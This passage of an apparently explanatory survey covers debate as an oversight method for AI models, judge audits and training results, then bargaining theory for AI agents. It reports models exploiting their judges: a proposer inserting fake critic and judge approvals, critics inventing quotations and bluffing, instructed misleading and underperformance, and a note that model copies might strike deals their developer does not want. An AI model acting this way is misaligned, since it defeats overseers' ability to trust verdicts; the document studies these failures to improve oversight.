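To find out how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. Among correct verdicts, the judges in the successful pairings checked 78 to 100 percent of the time, with or without a critic. gpt-oss-20B checked 67 to 82 percent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 percent with one. Qwen3-4B also checked less with a critic present. Nobody has yet compared Claude's labels with a person's reading of the same transcripts.

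The successful judges may also have done little real checking. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post on the same work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that the recall of Qwen3.5-35B, meaning the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's claims without checking them. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder, which could explain part of the drop.

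In the main results, the judge's score after a debate was within about three points of the critic's score in the successful pairings, so a developer who trusted the critic could have skipped the judge and got similar results. Debate uses a judge because the critic may not be trustworthy, and a judge that copies the critic gives little protection against that.

With only five pairings, the experiment can't show which condition matters more, because both held in the three successes and neither held in the two failures. The judge and the debaters also came from the same model family each time, so they may share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues describe the link between debate's benefit and the critic's advantage as a hypothesis that their data support.

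### Better judges and better prompts

Debate's advantage on the programming problems shrank when the judge improved. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. When judging answers alone, the new judge had a macro-F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the old one, while the score after debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

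The judge's instructions also affected the results. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to verify the program independently, which in some debates led it to report nonexistent bugs in correct programs. Removing these instructions raised the 35B judge's score after consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77 and barely changed its score after debate. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, debate's gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. However, the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in all four formats, partly because that model then broke the required output format more often.

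A developer should therefore try a better prompt and a stronger judge before adding a critic. A stronger judge isn't an option when the proposer is the strongest model available and nobody trusts a model that strong to be the judge. Adding more consultants doesn't seem to be a substitute for a critic. When a second consultant independently wrote and defended an answer, the score did not change significantly for the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

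### Mathematics, and two objections

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added results on competition mathematics, with between 721 and 745 problems for each pairing.

| Debaters and judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
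| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Consultancy made all three judges perform worse than they did alone, so it is an easy baseline to beat. For the gpt-oss pairing, debate's six-point gain over consultancy only returned the judge to the level it had reached alone. Elasky and colleagues count debate as helping in five of the eight combinations of models and subject. Compared with the judge alone, debate helped in four, because the gpt-oss result no longer counts as a gain.

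Their paper left mathematics out of the main experiment because the benchmarks grade only the final answer. In one pilot debate, the final answer was right, but the critic accepted the key step without checking it. The benchmark would count accepting that solution as a correct verdict, even though the reasoning had a gap.

Julian Michael, the first author of the 2023 study with human debaters, raised two objections in the discussion of the post. One was that macro-F1 gives a higher score to a judge that accepts and rejects about equally often. If half the answers are right, a judge that guesses at random has an accuracy of 50 percent however many it accepts, but its macro-F1 is 0.50 if it accepts half of them and 0.40 if it accepts 90 percent. Because consultancy makes judges more likely to accept an answer, macro-F1 could make debate look better even when judges can't tell right answers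 from wrong ones under either method.

Elasky and colleagues accepted the point and measured how much it mattered. On the programming problems, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing accepted 79 percent of answers after debate and 86 percent after consultancy. Random guessing at those rates would produce a difference of about one point, far less than the 14 points they had found. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for that pairing, almost 11 points for each of the two logic pairings, and 2.5 and 5.0 points for the two successful mathematics pairings.

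Elasky and colleagues also used Youden's J, the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. J is zero for any judge that guesses at random, however often it says yes. In the example of 100 answers, the judge with 81 percent accuracy has a J of 66/70 − 15/30, or 0.44, and the judge that accepts everything has a J of zero. Debate had a significantly higher J than consultancy in all five combinations that they count as successes.

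Michael also objected that a critic that is allowed to agree with the proposer is not really an opponent. He wrote that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format is not adversarial, and they plan to train models on both this format and a zero-sum one. So far, the results show what a second opinion adds when the critic can take either side and is told that it loses if it takes the wrong one, but not what happens when the proposer is trying to deceive the judge or the critic can win only by defeating the proposer.

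All these experiments also used free-form debate, in which debaters argue in ordinary prose without the theoretical protocols' requirement to divide a claim into parts. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of this approach in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### A few fact checks can mislead

If judges rely too much on what debaters say, one remedy is to let them check some facts. A small experiment in 2026 found that a few checks can be worse than none. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented countries, using descriptions that the judge could not read. The judge could ask another copy of the model, which had the descriptions, a limited number of yes-or-no questions about the debaters' claims.

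| Questions allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The last row comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the others. When a check turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, the 70B judge had usually asked the fact-checking model about a true statement by the honest debater, and the model had answered "no". In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty was paid "without dispute". The text said the penalty was paid and mentioned no dispute, but the model answered "no", which counted against the honest debater. The 8B judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and then trusted that debater's conclusion.

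Some of this harm comes from a careless fact-checker, which could have answered that the text did not address the point. The experiment also did not test judges without a debate, so the 70B judge's low starting error may be partly due to wrong answers that were easy to spot. But a person who checks two claims out of twenty could make the same mistakes, and a developer who gives judges a search tool should test whether it improves their verdicts.

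### An audit before using debate

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample of the intended work before using debate to produce rewards.

The developer should first check that the labels are correct. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, the same team found that judges accepted 90 percent of the programs labelled wrong after debate, compared with 30 percent when they read only the program. They traced the increase to faulty tasks and tests. One task described a range of dates that included both the first and the last day. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten values for 1 to 10 January, and the judge accepted them, but the test expected nine. An automated review found problems in 57 percent of the tasks.

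With reliable labels, the developer can score the judge alone, using the best prompt and the strongest trusted model available. The developer then scores the critic's decisions to agree or disagree with the same answers. If the critic does no better than the judge, there is little point in running debates. If it does better, the judge should rule again after reading the critic's statement.

A judge could still score high at this stage by copying the critic. A good critic makes few mistakes, so few cases in the sample will reveal copying. The developer should add more by instructing the critic to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. False objections matter most for code, where a critic can misread a correct program step by step and still sound convincing. Critics wrongly objected to correct work in 3.0 to 10.7 percent of the programming cases, but in less than 2 percent of the puzzles.

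| Result of the audit | What to do |
|---|---|
| The critic is no better than the judge alone | Improve the judge or find a better critic before trying debate |
| The critic is better, but the judge's score doesn't rise | Ask the critic for a specific counterexample, and ask the judge which check would settle the dispute and to carry it out |
| The judge's score rises, but it also follows the planted false critiques | Treat the verdict as no more trustworthy than the critic |
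| The judge's score rises and it resists the planted critiques | Use one critique per answer, and add rebuttals only if they improve the verdicts |

With a sample of about a hundred answers, a developer can detect only a large gain. The confidence intervals for debate's gain were 17 to 20 points wide with 120 puzzles and about 7 points wide with 976 programming problems. The sample should also closely resemble the real work, because a critic that finds bugs in short programs well may be no better than the judge at finding a hidden assumption in a research plan. Elasky and colleagues hope their findings will carry over to such work but have not tested this. Where no labels exist, a developer has to run the audit on the most similar work that has them and assume that the critic keeps its advantage.

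## Training models by debate

Training changes the debaters after every verdict, so a judge that passed an audit can fail later. A debate that adds little to a single decision may still be worth running if it improves the answers a model learns to give.

### How votes change the model

In their August 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues used one model for both roles, so each update changes the proposer and the critic together. Separate models would take twice the memory. But learning one role may interfere with learning the other, and two copies of a model may find it easier to collude. A training step works roughly like this:

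1. For each problem in a batch, the training program chooses at random whether to train the solution or the critique.
2. If it chooses the solution, the model writes several solutions independently, then one critique of each. If it chooses the critique, the model writes one solution and then several independent critiques of it.
3. The judge, which stays the same throughout, votes on each debate, and its votes set both rewards.
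4. The training algorithm makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. It learns only from the turn chosen in step 1.

Suppose the proposer gets a problem wrong and the critic writes three critiques of the solution. The judge gives the proposer six votes out of eight after reading the first critique, five after the second and one after the third. Each critique's reward is the share of votes the proposer lost, so the three earn 0.25, 0.375 and 0.875. All three respond to the same solution, so the differences come from the critiques and from chance in the voting. Training then favours the third critique. This is good if the critique identified the error, but a critique that swayed the judge with capital letters and invented quotations would earn the same reward.

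Only the proposer's opening answers matter after training, so Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, as long as pressure from the critic makes those answers correct. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as hard as possible whatever the merits of the case.

### An earlier experiment with assigned sides

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to debate can make a judge more accurate. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to argue for assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read the stories. Its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate example debates. Training a consultant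 to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar gain.

The debaters also learned to quote almost twice as much of the story as before. The consultant quoted less, and 98 percent of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy, however. The judge was right 77 percent of the time after a debate and 75 percent after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches.

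Arnesen and colleagues could not test whether debate teaches a model to give better answers, because they assigned the sides. The 2026 experiment let the proposer write its own answer.

### A measure of how well verdicts track the truth

To find out whether the debaters were exploiting the judge, Kenton and colleagues calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The formula uses the numbers of right answers accepted (true positives, TP), wrong answers rejected (true negatives, TN), wrong answers accepted (false positives, FP) and right answers rejected (false negatives, FN).

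MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 66 of them and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is (66 × 15 − 15 × 4) / √(81 × 70 × 30 × 19), or about 0.52. Later in training, 70 solutions are still right, but the judge now accepts 69 of them and 27 of the wrong ones. The share of solutions the judge accepts, and with it the proposer's reward, rises from 0.81 to 0.96, while the MCC falls to 0.20.

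The MCC also falls if the critic exploits the judge. If the judge accepts only 20 of the 70 right solutions and 3 of the 30 wrong ones, the MCC is again 0.20. A developer who sees it fall therefore has to look at the four counts to tell which debater is responsible.

The coefficient can also change with the share of answers that are right, even if the judge stays the same. A judge that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.52 when half the answers are right, but 0.42 when 90 percent are. Small changes in the proposer's accuracy have little effect. The same judge's MCC falls by less than 0.02 as the share of right answers rises from 65 to 75 percent.

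### Debate compared with a single player

The problems resembled those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Kenton and colleagues trained on half of them and measured accuracy on the other half. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

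| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on known answers. The researchers calculate a 99.9 percent probability that debate's peak is higher than that of training with the judge alone, but they note that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

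The two-point difference in peak accuracy matters less than how the methods performed after their peaks. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training continued, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak and the MCC held up for much longer. The table therefore makes the single-player method look better than it is, because the method keeps its peak accuracy only if someone stops training at that point.

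One late solution by the single-player model shows the kind of error the judge had come to accept. In the problem, a boss adds nine letters in order to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The model reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain and answered 2⁷, or 128, assuming that letter 9 would come next. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The model added approving remarks to its solution, written as if by the critic and the judge. The real judge repeated the reasoning and accepted the answer.

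The proposer trained by debate did not learn to impersonate the judge, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Its critic often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. In one debate, the proposer calculated a minimum at a value that no three positive numbers could produce. The critic explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the solution. At other times the critic quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which won it some votes but rarely a majority.

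Slower training may explain part of debate's advantage. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its single-player value. They also used only half of each batch to train the proposer to write solutions. The proposer in a debate therefore had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge in the same number of steps.

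Another test suggests that the debaters had largely finished learning. The researchers matched each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. Newer proposers did better against the same critic for about the first 40 percent of training, and newer critics improved for about the first quarter. After that, neither improved consistently. If slow training were the whole explanation, the proposer should then still have been improving or starting to exploit the judge. The researchers say they don't have a detailed explanation of why debate keeps the judge's verdicts accurate.

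### A weaker judge and an extra rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words, so it could no longer be expected to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit this judge even faster. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critique alone. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal had not helped.

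The arguments were poor. The critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. The proposer's rebuttals used bold type, capitals and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. In one debate, the critic told the judge to look closely at a derivative without naming any error, and the rebuttal let the proposer reply that the derivative was correct.

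The MCC started lower with the weakened judge and a rebuttal than with the normal judge and no rebuttal, but it fell at a similar rate. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. This would help anyone who has to use a weak judge, though the evidence is a comparison of two setups.

### Debaters told to mislead

In another test, the proposer had instructions to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it complied, though not always skilfully. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training, the proposer learned to ignore the instruction because correct solutions won more votes. Its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in runs without the instruction.

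The same recovery happened without a critic, so the judge's votes were enough to produce it. Debate again helped mainly by preserving accuracy afterwards. When the critic was also instructed to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer still reached roughly its usual peak accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model can drop an instruction in its prompt more easily than a habit from earlier training. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the correction of deliberate underperformance in small models.

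### Changes that did not help

Several alternatives did no better than training with the judge alone. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster, though one might expect a wrong solution to be easier to reject beside a correct one. In another, the proposer had to write in short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

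Preliminary debates that allowed a draw also failed to beat the single-player method, and so did debates with an untrained critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

They also trained critics on known answers, to see how much better a critic could become. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely. Either way, a critic that can recognise an error may still fail to get the judge to act on it.

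### The need for word limits

All these debate results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept training stable. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though the proposer's accuracy held up.

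Training can collapse if the judge rejects every solution, because right and wrong solutions then both earn zero and the proposer has nothing to learn from. The researchers think that exploiting the judge is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless something restrains the players.

A critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. The limit did little harm in contest mathematics, where a single mistaken step is often enough to make a solution wrong. But an objection to a research plan might need several pages, and that could also be enough for the critic to overwhelm the judge. The experiment does not show whether a workable limit exists for such plans.

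Mathematics also helps because a judge can often test an objection by calculation. Persuasive nonsense may be harder to detect where correctness is a matter of opinion. But the rule that only the final answer counts made the judge's job harder, because when the critic found a flaw in the reasoning, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right anyway.

### Why another experiment saw more judge hacking

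Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with less encouraging results. They trained the model Qwen3-30B-A3B on problems from MATH, an older and easier collection, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose more than with the judge alone but less than with known answers. But the judge's verdicts got worse. In debates where the critic spoke twice, they worsened sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

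The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. In the longer debates, it first called a solution correct and then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer can improve even while this happens. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90 percent of right solutions and 40 percent of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these figures to 20 and 5 percent. A right solution still earns more than a wrong one on average, so training still favours it. But the gap in acceptance rates has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 15, so the training signal is weaker.

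Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to saturation. The Qwen model could solve and check most of the MATH problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues capped its reasoning at 768 tokens (word fragments). When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find and can win more votes only by inventing errors that aren't there. The harder problems in the Google DeepMind experiment left both players more mathematics to learn.

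Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which reward the critic only for attacking and let it speak last. The critic can therefore tailor its attack to the solution and never has to defend that attack. But the critic also spoke last in the main Google DeepMind debates, where the judge's verdicts held up, so speaking last can't be the whole explanation.

The lack of a tight word limit is the most directly supported explanation, because removing the limit also let the critic dominate in the Google DeepMind experiment. But accuracy collapsed in one experiment and rose in the other. The experiments also used different models, judges and training methods, and Wells and colleagues showed only one run of each format. They suggest penalising a critic when the proposer exposes a false objection, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

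### Selecting answers instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a substitute. Instead of changing the model, the group generated many responses and selected the ones that did best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest format, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge, a weaker model (usually Qwen3.6-35B), then estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

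The method, called best-of-n, draws n solutions at random from the pool and keeps the one the judge rates highest. A larger n stands for more training. With n = 1, the top-rated of 50 solutions has a 2 percent chance of being selected, and with n = 10 about an 18 percent chance. The researchers can select critiques the same way, keeping the one that lowers the judge's rating most. This lets them vary the pressure on each debater separately.

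The main test used 28 questions: programming problems, visual puzzles and proofs in the proof checker Lean. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's rating alone raised the ratings but lowered accuracy, much as in reward hacking. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt results on the Lean proofs, where letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

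Selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference to average accuracy. A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped mostly because averaging the judge's ratings over them made the ratings more reliable. Suppose one solution gets ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 after three critiques, and another gets 0.6 each time. Averaging ranks the first solution higher, while counting only the most damaging critique ranks the second higher. Averaging is the better method if the damaging critique was a bluff, but not if it found a real bug.

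One of the group's examples shows how hard it can be to judge a critique. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. For a centre with two branches of one step each, it gave 6. The strongest critique gave the right answer as 4, and the judge's rating of the program fell to zero, compared with 0.59 after a weaker critique. Both answers were wrong. The right answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other.

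These results seem to conflict with the finding that an untrained critic is not enough. The amount of optimization pressure may explain the difference. Choosing among 50 solutions gives a proposer little chance to exploit a fixed critic's weaknesses, while a long training run gives it many. Arcadia Alignment suggests that stronger critics may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit ordinary ones. Best-of-n also can't produce a trick that the model never tries on its own. For cost reasons, the critics had no private reasoning, and they often raised several false objections before a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them.

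### Warning signs during a run

Most of these failures leave traces that a developer can watch for while training is still running.

| Sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, but accuracy on labelled problems doesn't | The proposer is exploiting the judge | Count the wrong answers the judge accepts |
| The critic wins almost every debate | The critic is exploiting the judge | Count the right answers the judge rejects |
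| Solutions mention the judge, the critic or the reward | The proposer is trying to influence the verdict directly | Delete the remarks and ask for a new verdict |
| Critiques reach the word limit and use more capitals or quotations | The critic is bluffing | Search the solution for each quotation |
| The judge's evaluations get shorter | The judge has stopped checking the work | Give it solutions with known errors |
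| Win rates stay constant | Both debaters have stopped learning, or both are improving equally | Match each debater against earlier and later opponents |

The first two checks need problems that have known answers and aren't used in training. Two hundred problems are enough to detect a collapse, but not the two-point difference between the peaks of debate and single-player training, because the margin of error at 75 percent accuracy is about six points either way. Where there are no known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in their place.

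Reward on new problems doesn't reliably show whether a model has learned to fool its judge. A model that has only memorised its training problems earns less reward on unfamiliar ones, but a trick that fools the judge often works on both. Kenton and colleagues found a much smaller gap in reward between training and validation problems when an AI judge set the reward than when known answers did. They suspect that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model learned to exploit the judge sooner.

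None of the signs is conclusive by itself. The weakened judge's evaluations became shorter in every format, including debates with rebuttals, the format that best preserved accuracy. A technical fault can also make scores look good. In the small experiment by Guan and Hou, some apparently perfect scores came from debates where the model failed to give a valid probability, so there was nothing to score. A developer should count invalid outputs separately.

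When a warning sign appears, the developer can return to an earlier saved version of the model and change the rules or the judge before continuing. Deducting reward for the sign itself is riskier. For example, a critic penalized for using capital letters may learn to bluff without them, leaving the developer with one less way to notice the bluffing.

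## Letting AI systems bargain over resources

AI agents that buy, sell or share computing time have something to offer each other, unlike the debaters in the training runs described so far. Bargaining theory gives some idea of which deals these agents will make and on what terms.

### Dividing 100 units of computing time

Suppose two AI agents, Alice and Bob, can share 100 units of computing time if they agree on how to divide it. If they fail to agree, Alice gets 20 units from another source and Bob gets 40. These fallbacks are called the disagreement point. They add up to 60, so a deal creates a surplus of 40 units.

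Alice won't accept less than 20 and Bob won't accept less than 40, but Alice could still end up with anything from 20 to 60. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose. For each possible division, subtract each side's fallback from what it would get, then multiply the two gains. The Nash solution is the division with the largest product. If Alice gets x units, the product is:

(x − 20) × (100 − x − 40) = (x − 20)(60 − x)

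This is largest when Alice gets 40 units, halfway between 20 and 60, and Bob gets 60. Each gains 20, so the product is 400. Giving them 50 each would mean gains of 30 and 10, with a product of 300.

The surplus divides equally here because each extra unit is worth the same to both agents. If Bob had no use for more than 50 units, the Nash solution would give him 50 and Alice the other 50.

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. It never chooses a division when another would be better for one side and no worse for the other. It treats bargainers in identical positions identically. Its choice stays the same if either side's benefit is measured on a different scale, or if a division it did not choose is removed from the options. These are reasonable conditions for an arbitrator, but actual bargainers may agree on a different division.

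### What a threat is worth

When two sides split the surplus equally, each gets the value of its fallback plus half the surplus. If Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units and their fallbacks are worth a and b, Alice gets a + (100 − a − b)/2, which simplifies to (100 + a − b)/2. Her share depends only on the difference between the two fallbacks, so she gains half a unit for every unit she lowers Bob's fallback by.

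Suppose Alice can block Bob's other source and cut his fallback from 40 to 20. The surplus grows to 60, and they settle at 50 each. Alice gains 10 units without carrying out the threat, and Bob loses 10 because there are still only 100 units to divide.

A threat can help the side that makes it even if carrying it out would hurt that side too. If Alice would lose 10 of her own 20 units by blocking Bob's source, the fallbacks become 10 and 20, and she gets 45 units instead of 40. The threat works as long as Bob believes it and would lose more from it than Alice would. But if the talks did fail, Alice would do better to leave Bob's source alone and keep the 10 units, and Bob may realise this. When Nash extended his theory to threats in 1953, he assumed that both sides had to carry out their threats if talks failed.

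Bob would give up as many as 10 units to make his fallback safe. Any resources the two agents use to attack or protect fallbacks are wasted.

The split of 50 each results from a threat here, but an outsider who sees only the final division could easily think it fairer than 40 and 60. Alice would also get 50 if she found a better source of her own and raised her fallback to 40 without lowering anyone else's. To tell the two cases apart, an overseer has to know what each side could have got without a deal, and why. The same arithmetic would apply if debaters bargained over a side payment for a critic's silence.

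### What private information costs

So far, Alice and Bob have known each other's fallbacks. If each knows only its own, both have a reason to bluff, and some worthwhile deals fail. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining rules can fully prevent these failures.

Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one item that they can't divide. Each side knows what the item is worth to itself but knows only how likely the other side's possible values are. The two values are independent and come from continuous ranges that overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. Both sides care only about their average gain. Under these conditions, no rules can have all of the following properties:

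- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Each side does best by reporting its true value if the other side does too.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money to it.

Rules that allow bluffing can't get around this. A mediator could ask both sides for their true values and then bluff on their behalf exactly as they would have done, so each side would do best by telling the mediator the truth.

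Suppose Bob owns a block of computing time that Alice wants to buy, and its value to each agent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 credits. Each secretly writes down a price. If Alice's offer is at least as high as Bob's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. If the block is worth 50 to Bob and 70 to Alice, and both are honest, they trade at 60 and gain 10 credits each. But Alice can do better on average by offering less than the block is worth to her, and Bob by asking for more than it is worth to him.

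In the best-known equilibrium of this game, Alice offers two thirds of her value plus 8⅓, and Bob asks for two thirds of his value plus 25. Alice offers 55 and Bob asks for about 58, so they lose a deal worth 20 credits. If the block were worth 80 to Alice, she would offer about 62, and they would trade at 60.

Alice and Bob trade only when Alice's value exceeds Bob's by at least 25, so about 44 percent of worthwhile deals fail. The failed deals are the ones with the least to gain, and together they account for about 16 percent of the total possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary rules without a subsidy do better in this example.

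The theorem doesn't apply if the ranges don't overlap. If both agents knew that the block was worth less than 40 to Bob and more than 60 to Alice, both would always gain from trading at a fixed price of 50. The theorem also doesn't apply if the agents know each other's values. Two copies of one model with similar instructions might guess these values accurately, and then private information would do little to prevent a deal between them, including one their developer doesn't want.

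### People and models in the same trading game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI models in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, the first gains $0.30 by swapping it for the second's green chip, and the second gains $0.40. Players take turns proposing trades, nine in all, and can't discuss them.

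The researchers ran 144 games with 216 people and then repeated the same starting positions with AI models. They also wrote a program that estimates the other players' values from the trades they accept or reject, then proposes whatever trade has the highest expected gain for itself. They compared each group's total gain with the largest gain that any set of trades could have achieved without leaving a player worse off.

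The programs reached 74 to 80 percent of this maximum, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o reached 54 to 69 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42 to 45 percent. With three colours, GPT-4o scored 62 percent and people 59 percent. Qian and colleagues cite the Myerson-Satterthwaite result as a reason not to expect any player to reach the maximum. But the programs faced the same private information and scored higher, so part of the shortfall for people and the language models comes from plain mistakes.

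GPT-4o and the people got similar results in different ways. People tended to propose swaps of roughly equal numbers of chips, which other people often turned down. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, sometimes at a loss, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. These quick agreements could rule out better ones later. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by trading away nine red chips, then had too few left for an offer worth $2.00.

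Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment can't show how much a tougher opponent would have taken from GPT-4o. The setup also favored the programs, which assumed that other players would accept any trade that benefited them. That was true in a group of identical programs, but people who reject lopsided offers would have been harder to trade with.

The two language models date from May 2024. More recent agents from the leading developers bargain at about the level of MBA students, according to *PieArena* (2026). The paper draws on 167 human sessions at a business school and more than 25,000 negotiations between agents.

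### Agreements that come late or lose money

Private information can also delay deals rather than prevent them. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over a supply contract. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. The two sides exchanged proposals for a quantity and a total payment, and a deal lost value with every round it took.

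The agents agreed in 98.9 percent of 9,840 negotiations, and their contracts captured 95.4 percent of the possible surplus before subtracting losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while ideally rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. This delay destroyed between 21 and 34 percent of the possible surplus, depending on how quickly deals lost value. For example, if a deal loses 10 percent of its value with each extra round, a deal in the third round is worth 81 percent of the same deal in the first. Liang and Xu treat the loss from waiting as a stress test. Software agents can exchange three proposals quickly, so the loss would often be smaller in practice.

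A high rate of agreement can also hide bad contracts. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the strongest. A firm using a weak model could prevent this by having ordinary software calculate the profit before the model signs.

Even a sensible contract is worth little if one side can't deliver. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) tests this in a simulation of six countries that bargain over tariffs and shares of trade. After the countries sign, the simulation calculates how much each exporter can supply. Agents with a simple prompt agreed 75 percent of the time but scored only 57.1 out of 100 on an index of economic health. An agent that kept a record of how its earlier deals turned out scored 68.8. Developers who count only signed deals would miss this difference.

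### Project Deal

Most of these experiments use invented goods, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real possessions on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should negotiate. The agents, each with a budget of $100, then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the messaging program Slack, with no human involvement. In the market whose results counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods in person.

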